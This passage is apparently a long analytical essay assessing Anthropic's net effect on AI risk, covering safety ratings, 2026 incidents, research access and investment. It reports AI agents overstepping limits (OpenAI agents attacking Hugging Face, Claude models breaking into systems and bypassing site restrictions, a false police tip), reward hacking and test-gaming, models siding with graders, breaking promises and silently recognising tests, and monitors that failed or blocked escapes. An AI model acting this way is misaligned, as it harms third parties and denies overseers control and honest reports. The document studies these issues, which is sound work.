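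Chinese developers are especially hard to judge by ratings of written policy. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no safety framework, and the reviewers attributed all three companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. This affects how much credit or blame the companies deserve, but not how dangerous they are, because a precaution required by law prevents as much harm as a voluntary one. In the 2025 edition, the institute found that Chinese rules gave firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators than their Western counterparts had. But the binding duties it named were labelling AI content and reporting incidents, and neither does much to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

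### Practices that outsiders can check

Closed and open developers differ most clearly in their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, models trained to spot help with chemical and biological weapons, and pays outsiders to find ways around them. A company that releases its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't screen this way, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The index gives Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C- for current harms, above Meta's D- and xAI's F, but only one of the nine indicators behind that grade covers whether users can train the safeguards away.

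The security of model weights may matter more, because a thief who copies a careful company's model can run it without the company's safeguards. Outsiders know very little about this security, and the Future of Life Institute did not grade it because companies rarely disclose what they do. In its policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security than it promises to provide. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends that developers reach roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means withstanding most operations by the most capable state hackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard.

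The reviewers praised Anthropic's alignment tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. They credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more about its models' misaligned tendencies than its peers did, and found that xAI had published no data on whether its models can do AI research. Developers usually publish the results of these tests in system cards, the reports they write about their own new models. The institute had to assume that company reports were true.

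Monitoring of internal use is harder to compare because much of it is still only planned. Anthropic aims for "eyes on everything", which would mean logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for sabotage, security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one part that already works, a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test before the action runs and then alerts a person.

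Outside review helps most when someone has the power to act on it. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested expert review its risk reports. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They also criticised Google DeepMind because outsiders can't tell which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

### The incidents of 2026

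Between January and August 2026, AI models from both leading companies took unauthorised actions on real systems. These cases became public from July onwards, and they test whether the precautions worked.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | Hugging Face found the breach, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
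| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's incident |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into another system | January | 9 September | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeds its instructions in a government test | By early August | 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

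The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program scoring their test, though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the findings.

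OpenAI's monitoring failed, and the company did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack peaked, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, still unaware that its agents were responsible.

Anthropic was no better at noticing break-ins. It first searched 141,000 test transcripts and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that a fourth break-in was discovered in August, about seven months after it happened. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

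The models' behaviour does favour Anthropic somewhat. In all four break-ins, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Fortune (2026) reported that one model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. The OpenAI agents knew they were going beyond their task and carried on. But they ran under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main driver of the attack was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks and were allowed a very large amount of reasoning. Nobody knows how Claude would have behaved under those conditions.

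Claude's record on live websites is also mixed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

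### Why more disclosure can make a developer look worse

The number of incidents the public hears about is

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published

Suppose one company has 10 incidents, detects 80 percent of them and publishes all the ones it detects. Another has 40, detects 20 percent and publishes half of the ones it detects. The public hears of eight incidents at the first company and four at the second, so the second looks twice as safe even though it had four times as many incidents.

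Fortune reported that none of the organisations Claude broke into in the first three cases had noticed before Anthropic told them. A spam filter caught the false police tip before any detective saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). These cases might never have become public if Anthropic had kept quiet. Publishing them brought it headlines and a rebuke from the Philadelphia police. OpenAI had less choice about disclosure, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

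A clean record at a secretive company is little evidence of safety. DeepSeek and Mistral got a D- for information sharing. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

Comparing two companies' published rates of misbehaviour means little unless their models had the same opportunities to misbehave and the reviewers used the same definition. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, or about two in 100,000. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the British government's test, or 21 percent. That is about ten thousand times the first rate, but the testers had deliberately given the model internet access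 and counted any harmful step outside the task, whereas Anthropic was counting break-ins.

### From a better score to a lower hazard

No rating gives a value for *r*, and neither of the following ways to derive one has any evidence behind it. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 percent, nearly twice the median of 18. If hazard is inversely proportional to the score, Anthropic's is about half that of a typical company, and *r* is 0.53. If hazard is instead proportional to how far a company falls short of full marks, which is 66 points for Anthropic and 82 for the median company, *r* is 0.80. With *q* at 0.3, total risk falls by 14 percent under the first assumption and 6 percent under the second.

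A developer may also score highly while guarding against only part of the danger. Suppose a replacement's hazard is 10 percent, with 3 percentage points from misuse, 3 from stolen weights and 4 from misaligned models. A developer that halves the risk from misuse and changes nothing else has a hazard of 8.5 percent, so *r* is 0.85 and total risk falls by less than 5 percent.

The safety margin is largest when controlling a superintelligent system is hard enough that a careless company would fail but easy enough that a careful one would succeed. If nobody knows how to control such a system, both companies fail and *r* is close to 1. The index's reviewers called the industry's work on existential safety "entirely inadequate", which is some evidence for this case. If control turns out to be easy, even careless companies will mostly succeed, and extra care can remove little risk.

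One test of the ratings is whether they predict later failures. Evidence collection for the index ended five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its reviewers had just ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment. The two companies at the top of the index then reported the year's best-known incidents. These incidents don't refute the index, because those companies also have some of the most capable models and publish more than most. A fair test would compare companies with about equally capable models, using incidents counted by outsiders.

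Governments could produce better evidence by running the same test on every developer's models. They would need more runs than the British test, whose nine failures in 43 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of about 11 to 35 percent. To distinguish reliably between a model that fails 20 percent of the time and one that fails 10 percent, testers would need about 200 runs of each. They should test each model with its normal safeguards on and with them off, and should also test open-weight models after someone has tried to train the safeguards away.

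Other parts of the hazard need separate tests. An auditor could plant fake violations in a company's logs and count how many its monitors catch. This would also supply the detection rate that is missing when comparing published incidents. Hired attackers could try to steal a dummy set of model weights.

The results would still describe small failures of today's models, and a company that prevents those might not prevent a catastrophe. Researchers could partly test this connection by following several generations of models to see whether developers with fewer minor failures in one generation have fewer serious ones in the next. To get from serious failures to catastrophe, they would have to ask experts how likely a catastrophe is if Anthropic builds the decisive system, and how likely if OpenAI does. Dividing the first probability by the second gives *r*.

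## Whether safety research requires building frontier models

A developer that works out how to build safe models and publishes the method could make its rivals' systems safer as well as its own. Anthropic gives this as one of the main reasons for its existence. It argues that much of the research is possible only with the most capable models, so an organisation that puts safety first has to build them.

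### The argument in *Core Views*

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) offers four reasons for studying large models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how problems and methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

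According to a footnote, Anthropic thinks that ordinary customer access is not enough to study a model's inner workings or how training changes it, and that it has to develop the model itself.

Anthropic admitted that building frontier models might speed up dangerous technology, but thought it would be worse to keep the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

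*Core Views* does not explain who pays. Anthropic supplied that part in *Claude's constitution*, its 2026 document on how its models should behave, which credits commercial success with allowing research on frontier models. Together, the two documents rest on four premises:

1. Need: some important safety research requires models at or near the frontier.
2. Access: researchers can get what they need from those models only inside a company that builds them.
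3. Cost: sales can pay for the research, and the research is worth the acceleration that comes with it.
4. Use: whoever builds the most dangerous systems will apply the results.

If other labs don't use the research, it protects only the developer's own models, and the safety margin already counts that benefit. Andy Matuschak criticises the essay on this point in his notes, asking why other labs would pay any attention to safety work that Anthropic published. Amodei now answers that other companies can adopt technical safety methods once they are public, but the argument requires that they actually do.

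The claim that safety research needs frontier models applies to only some of that research. In the same essay, Anthropic also planned to train traits such as deception into small models, too weak to be dangerous, and study them there. Recent studies give some idea of how much of the valuable research needs more capable models.

### Cheating among 20,000 agents

One large study needed little more than the model access any customer can buy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to find out whether they pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass, and a rule against cheating on the tests. The agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test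 expected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

A developer could act on this finding, which Vaid made without looking inside any frontier model. The effect did not require an especially capable model. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent in the older GPT-4.1, and two open models small enough to run on one chip also showed the effect.

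Customer access was less useful for explaining the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its alignment training may be the reason, but testing that would require comparing models trained in different ways. Vaid could look for an internal cause only in Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. A detector trained on that model's internal activity scored 0 when the model worked alone, 0.49 when it could see an accepted cheat, and 1 when it had permission to cheat.

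### An experiment that outsiders could not fully repeat

Outsiders can query and retrain a model with open weights, but they may not get the same results as a company using its own models.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on the company's real coding tasks, after giving them documents that described ways to cheat. In unrelated situations, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be better aligned than they were. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* compares this experiment with a reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute, which used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and problems from programming contests. The institute's models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned much less consistently.

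The difference could come from the models, the tasks or an earlier stage of training. The institute could not tell which, because Anthropic had published neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. This is good evidence for the access premise. It also shows a weakness of research inside companies, because outsiders can't easily check whether a finding applies beyond one company's models. The open study showed that cheating does not always lead to wider misalignment, which Anthropic's experiment alone could not have shown.

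### Old checkpoints of o3

To learn how a behaviour develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites an argument by Saphra that people who examine only the finished model may be wrong about what a structure inside it does or where it came from.

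*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. Most of the researchers, including Højmark, work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Normally nobody can tell, because the grader rewards what the developers want.

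*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether a model sides with its grader when the grader and users disagree. The researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on made-up documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader liked, the model was siding with the grader. The paper reports 36 retrained models for each of four checkpoints, or 144 in all. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more. When the made-up disagreement did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

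The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

Apollo could not have done this research without OpenAI. But o3 came out in April 2025, so by July 2026 it was well behind the frontier. The researchers needed a developer's cooperation, though they didn't need one of the best models of the day or a developer founded for the sake of safety.

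They had checked their method on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which they retrained through a rented service. In a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original. Outsiders can therefore develop such a method on open models and seek access to closed ones only for the final experiment.

### Reading Claude's internal activity

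The best case for in-house work among these studies comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English. One copy of the model turns the numbers that make up this activity into a description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

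The team used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An outsider would have needed both the unreleased model and its training data to discover this.

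The tool also detected cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this happened on 26 percent of problems in a common coding benchmark, and in under 1 percent of real conversations from users who agreed to let Anthropic train on them. Only the developer holds those conversations. The comparison matters because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does in use.

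The descriptions can be wrong in their details, so the team checked its findings by other methods. The idea did not require a frontier laboratory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at the same time. Anthropic has also released the training code and versions of the tool for popular open models.

| Access that the researchers needed | Study | Could people outside a frontier developer do it? |
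|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Vaid | Yes |
| Open weights and the means to retrain them | UK AI Security Institute's reproduction | Yes, with enough chips |
| Training checkpoints of a closed model | Højmark and colleagues | Only with the developer's help |
| Weights and training data of an unreleased model | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The method, yes; the check of Opus 4.6, only with Anthropic's help |
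| A company's full training process | MacDiarmid and colleagues | In part, with less consistent results |

These five studies show that needing a developer's private materials is different from needing a frontier model. Because they were chosen for their variety, they can't show what fraction of all safety research needs a frontier developer.

### What ownership adds

An outside group can get some private access by agreement. Apollo worked with OpenAI on *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which tested several companies' models for hidden misalignment and tried an early method of reducing it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case. Anthropic's embedded evaluators now have even wider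 access.

But an outside partner needs the developer's permission, and the developer can refuse a request, limit what the partner publishes, or hand over the model too late for the results to change anything. The developer's own staff can try many ideas that fail without negotiating for each one, and they can fix the problems they find. Fraser-Taliente's team traced the language problem to its source while Anthropic could still correct it, though only Claude benefited directly.

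If AI systems do more of the alignment research, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers, the company that owns the best model can also use it for this research before anyone else. Outsiders have to wait for the release and then pay for every run.

If a safety-focused company stayed a few months behind the most advanced developers, its researchers would see new problems a few months late. That delay might hardly have mattered in 2023, but it could matter a great deal later if the first model with some dangerous trait is also the one that causes a catastrophe. The clearest warning of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, did come from one of the most advanced developers, but it was OpenAI, so people learned of the danger without a safety-focused company having to build the model.

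A company that stayed behind the frontier would also avoid causing much of the acceleration, unless it pushed the leader to move faster. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's ethics, includes the claim that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. On this account, Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed.

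The argument that safety research requires frontier models supports being near the frontier much better than it supports leading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gives a different reason for leading. He says a leading company has more influence in moving others towards safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### What the same people would have done elsewhere

Without Anthropic, some of its safety researchers would be doing their research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with much the same access to frontier models. Others would be at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute, using open models. *Core Views* itself mentions that some of Anthropic's staff had found understandable components inside image-recognition models before the company existed.

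In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes spending more than six years at a charitable funder, where he led a team investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. None of that work required owning a frontier model. At Anthropic he works on Claude's character and constitution, which he could do only at the company that develops Claude. The right comparison is between these two kinds of work, and a gain for one may come at the expense of the other.

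One way to do the sum is to measure the research in months of preparation. Let *m* be the months of preparation that a developer's safety team gives the world, *s* the share that the same people would have produced elsewhere, and *a* the months by which the developer brings dangerous capabilities forward. Then

net gain in months = m × (1 − s) − a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team's work produces six months of safety progress and that its members would have produced 60 percent of this elsewhere. The developer then adds 2.4 months. If it also brought capabilities forward by three months, the world is 0.6 months worse off. If the team's members would have produced only 50 percent elsewhere, the two effects would cancel.

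This is another way to estimate effects already in the three-part formula, so adding the result to them would count those effects twice. It also treats all months as interchangeable. If the three lost months would have gone to research that more people can't speed up, six months' worth of work that is easy to divide among people may not make up for them.

The value of *m* depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks well of the company if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them. If they are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In that case *m* may be close to zero even if the team publishes a great deal, unless its results persuade people to halt development. *Core Views* says that gathering the evidence for a halt is Anthropic's task if safety proves almost impossible.

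Safety work can also add to *a*, as critics say RLHF has. Anthropic defends RLHF as safety research because later methods built on it, including Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide a model's training. The two views are compatible, so an estimate should count RLHF both as adding to *a* and as a safety benefit. Work like Højmark's, which measures a bad tendency without removing it, probably adds much less to *a*.

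### Six percent of research computing power

Staying at the frontier is expensive. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. No university could pay that, and a charity probably couldn't either. If safety research needs a company's own frontier models, sales are the obvious way to fund it.

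Only a small part of the money goes to safety research, however. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, safety research used less than $600 million of computing power in the quarter, because the $10 billion also covers serving customers. If half of the $10 billion went to research, safety research used about $300 million. That would still be a very large safety programme, but other research used nearly 16 times as much. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

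The 6 percent may understate the safety effort because it covers computing power but not salaries, and some safety work needs many people and few chips. The figure also depends on what counts as safety. A company that counts projects like RLHF as safety will report a higher share than one that counts them as product development, even if both do the same work.

Defenders can reply that the other 94 percent keeps a frontier model available to study, but that is fair only if the safety team needs one. A team that could do its work on last year's checkpoints would not need a company spending $10 billion a quarter to train and sell the next model.

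Customers also compete with safety researchers for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. In the basic version, shifting more computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the danger starts higher. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they suggest a test of the cost premise. A company that sells models to fund safety should be willing to turn away some customers when its safety researchers are short of chips.

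### Results that would settle the dispute

The most convincing evidence would be a safety method that outsiders could not have produced and that measurably reduced dangerous behaviour in rivals' models when they used it. Anthropic's tool for reading Claude's internal activity partly meets this standard, because it helped find a real fault and other people can now use it. But Chalnev's independent work suggests that the method would have existed anyway, perhaps at a smaller scale. To count as a gain for the whole field, the tool would also have to help a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind find problems that its existing methods had missed.

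The first goal in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Solutions from Anthropic, a rival or a university would all meet that goal, so meeting it would not show how much Anthropic contributed.

A panel with no ties to the company could produce better evidence by reviewing the 30 most important safety results of the past five years, including some from outside the big companies. For each result, it would find out what access to models the researchers used, whether they could have used less, and how long other people took to reach the same result independently. If outsiders typically did so within six months using open models, a developer's private access typically sped up those results by six months at most. The panel should also ask rival developers which methods they use in training or monitoring, since a citation doesn't show that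 anyone applied the idea.

An experiment could test the access premise more directly. Several developers could offer old checkpoints, the means to retrain them and a sample of training data to outside teams chosen by lottery from qualified applicants. The other applicants would keep ordinary customer access and receive the same budget. After two years, judges who did not know which teams had won could count the findings from each group that had led a developer to change how it trains its models. If the winners did as well as the developers' own safety teams, researchers would need access to frontier companies but would not need to found another one. If they did much worse despite having the same materials, that would support Anthropic's claim that the work has to happen inside.

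## Money and skilled people drawn into AI by one developer's results

The sales that pay for Anthropic's safety research also show investors that frontier models make money. A striking result from one developer leads other people to put money and careers into AI, including some who would otherwise have done something else. That extra money and talent can bring dangerous capabilities closer even if the developer later slows down.

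### How a result attracts money

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a new kind of model costs $1 billion and the model will be worth $4 billion if it works. An investor who gives it a 10 percent chance of working expects to lose $600 million, so they don't invest. Then another company shows that the method works. The investor raises their estimate to 60 percent and now expects the same project to make $1.4 billion in profit.

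Rivals also learn from the demonstration which approach to spend on, so they can skip the ones that failed. Sales show that customers will pay, which a laboratory result cannot. But a strong result can also deter investors. If the leader looks likely to take most of the market, a follower's model may be worth only $1.5 billion, and at a 60 percent chance of success the project again loses money on average.

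### New money and diverted money

Money enlarges frontier AI only if it would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A dollar that an investor would have given to OpenAI and gives to Anthropic instead changes who spends it, but not the total. A simple account is

net addition = money raised × share new to frontier AI + rivals' extra spending

Suppose a developer raises $10 billion, of which 40 percent would not otherwise have gone to frontier AI. Its success also leads rivals to spend an extra $3 billion. The net addition is $4 billion plus $3 billion, or $7 billion.

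The other $6 billion would have gone to the rivals, so their combined budgets fall by $3 billion even though they are trying harder. Subtracting that fall from the developer's $10 billion again gives $7 billion, but an analyst who looked only at the rivals' budgets might conclude that the developer had shrunk the field. Entering the fall in the formula as "rivals' extra spending" would wrongly give $1 billion, because it would count the diverted money twice.

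Some of the new money may have reached frontier AI later even without the developer. If the $4 billion would have arrived two years later anyway, the developer has enlarged the field for two years, and a year-by-year account should subtract the $4 billion in the year it would have arrived. Only the part of the net addition that reaches rivals counts towards rivals' response, and they can spend it on moving faster or on being more cautious.

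People disagree widely about how much of the money is new to AI. When Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, one commenter on an online forum argued that without Anthropic the money would have gone to an AI company that cared nothing for alignment, which would mean almost none of it was new. Another replied that no such company could have competed with OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders were the people who had scaled up OpenAI's models. Amazon would then have had nowhere to put the money, so nearly all of it would be new. The commenters also disagreed about whether two later startups, xAI and Inflection, emerged because Anthropic had intensified the race or would have appeared after ChatGPT anyway.

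Some investors choose between developers. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank became a major backer of OpenAI, calls passing on Anthropic in 2023 a "mistake", according to *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (Dina, 2026). If Son had invested, Anthropic might have received some of the money that later went to OpenAI.

### GPT-3 and the scaling results of 2020

In January 2020, a group at OpenAI that included several future founders of Anthropic showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power grow. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers that June, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Together, these results showed anyone with enough money how to get a better model.

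Investors hardly reacted in 2020. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put private investment in AI companies that year at a record of more than $40 billion, but this was only 9.3 percent more than in 2019, compared with growth of 59 percent between 2017 and 2018. The number of newly funded companies fell for the third year running. However, the pandemic was disrupting business everywhere, and the investment total covers all kinds of AI companies, so a few hundred million dollars moving into language models would not show up in it.

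Large companies responded unevenly to GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of it, and Google's head of AI research urged his teams to pool their chips and train one giant model. Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Meta's researchers asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. The method was public in 2020, but companies committed large budgets only after there were customers. Rivals' extra spending in the first two years after GPT-3 was therefore probably small. However, ChatGPT was built on GPT-3's successors, so some of the later spending traces back to GPT-3.

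Investors can also commit money before the result that seems to have attracted it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 won over Bill Gates, and then supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 chips that OpenAI wanted for GPT-3. The investment helped OpenAI build GPT-3, so it can't have been a response to that model's results.

### Coding agents and the large models of 2025 and 2026

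Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February 2025. The next month it closed a $3.5 billion funding round at a valuation of $61.5 billion (Faisal, 2026, *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*). Investors negotiate such rounds for weeks or months and had probably agreed on much of this one before the preview, so the timing is only weak evidence of a connection. DeepSeek had also just released its R1 model, which gave investors a reason to doubt that any lead gained through heavy spending would last.

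In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports that strong demand pushed the price above the company's initial range. Further share sales and a private placement brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The US$1.5 trillion valuation was about 24 times that of March 2025.

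How much of the $119.5 billion was new to frontier AI depends on where it would otherwise have gone. When an investor sells Microsoft shares to buy Anthropic's, Anthropic gains cash and Microsoft's budget stays the same, because Microsoft builds data centres with its earnings and borrowed money, and its shares simply pass to another investor. Almost all of that money can therefore be new to the people training models, even though the investor appears to have only moved it between AI companies. Money that would have gone into OpenAI's next funding round is not new in this sense, because OpenAI would have spent it.

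EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic may have drawn investment that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but investors may instead have become less enthusiastic about both companies, since Anthropic's own valuation fell short of an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

The private placement raised $26 billion from backers including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Google might otherwise have spent its share on its own models. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, so some of the money will return to Google as revenue and pay for more data centres. The same dollar can then be counted in both companies' spending. The possible overlap is large because Anthropic's filing showed more than $900 billion in commitments to buy computing power,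 according to Blake's *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation* (2026).

Capital spending by the biggest cloud and internet companies gives a rough idea of how much the whole field is building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared what four of them planned to spend in 2026, in billions of dollars, at three points in the year:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
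| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Added up company by company, planned spending rose by $85 billion to $90 billion between January and July. In those months Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and its coding products unsettled software shares. But $35 billion of the rise came from Microsoft, whose January figure was only an estimate. Spending was also already growing fast. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level, and much of that growth came before Mythos. Anthropic's results could explain anywhere from almost none to all of the remaining $50 billion or so.

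After July the plans barely changed, though developers kept releasing much stronger models. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. When suppliers can't build any faster, a new demonstration mostly affects who gets the chips and how much they pay.

### Founders, recruits and pay

A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't add to the number of people working on frontier AI unless OpenAI fills the vacancy with someone new to the field. Suppose a developer hires 100 researchers, 60 from rivals and 40 from outside the field, and the rivals then fill 30 of the vacancies with newcomers. The field gains 70 researchers, 40 hired by the developer and 30 by its rivals.

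Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020 and launched the company four weeks later, according to Digital Journal's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI lost several of the people behind GPT-3, but it still released ChatGPT within two years. Investors could now choose between two companies with experience of building GPT-3, and each could hire and train newcomers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Splitting a team also wastes effort, because the two companies repeat each other's experiments.

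Critics of Anthropic worry most about recruits who would never have worked for its rivals. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they want the company at the frontier, and would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, Anthropic has added those people to capabilities research, whatever they did before. Any who left safety jobs also reduced the number of people working on safety. Samin's number is an assertion, but Anthropic certainly had such people to recruit from. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* says that many early and senior employees identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or had worked for its organisations.

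Defenders reply that when worried people refuse these jobs, less worried people take them, and progress slows only slightly. This is plausible when a job has hundreds of qualified applicants, but much less plausible when the people refusing are the handful who had scaled up GPT-3. Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised effective altruists for supplying early money and talent to leading AI companies. He was highly uncertain about the movement's overall effect on AI risk, but thought it was probably good.

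Because companies compete on pay, spending is a poor measure of how many people have joined the field. If companies double their budgets for researchers and pay per researcher rises by 60 percent, they employ only 25 percent more researchers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers mainly move people who already work on frontier models between companies, though news of them may lead students and physicists to change fields a few years later.

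### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

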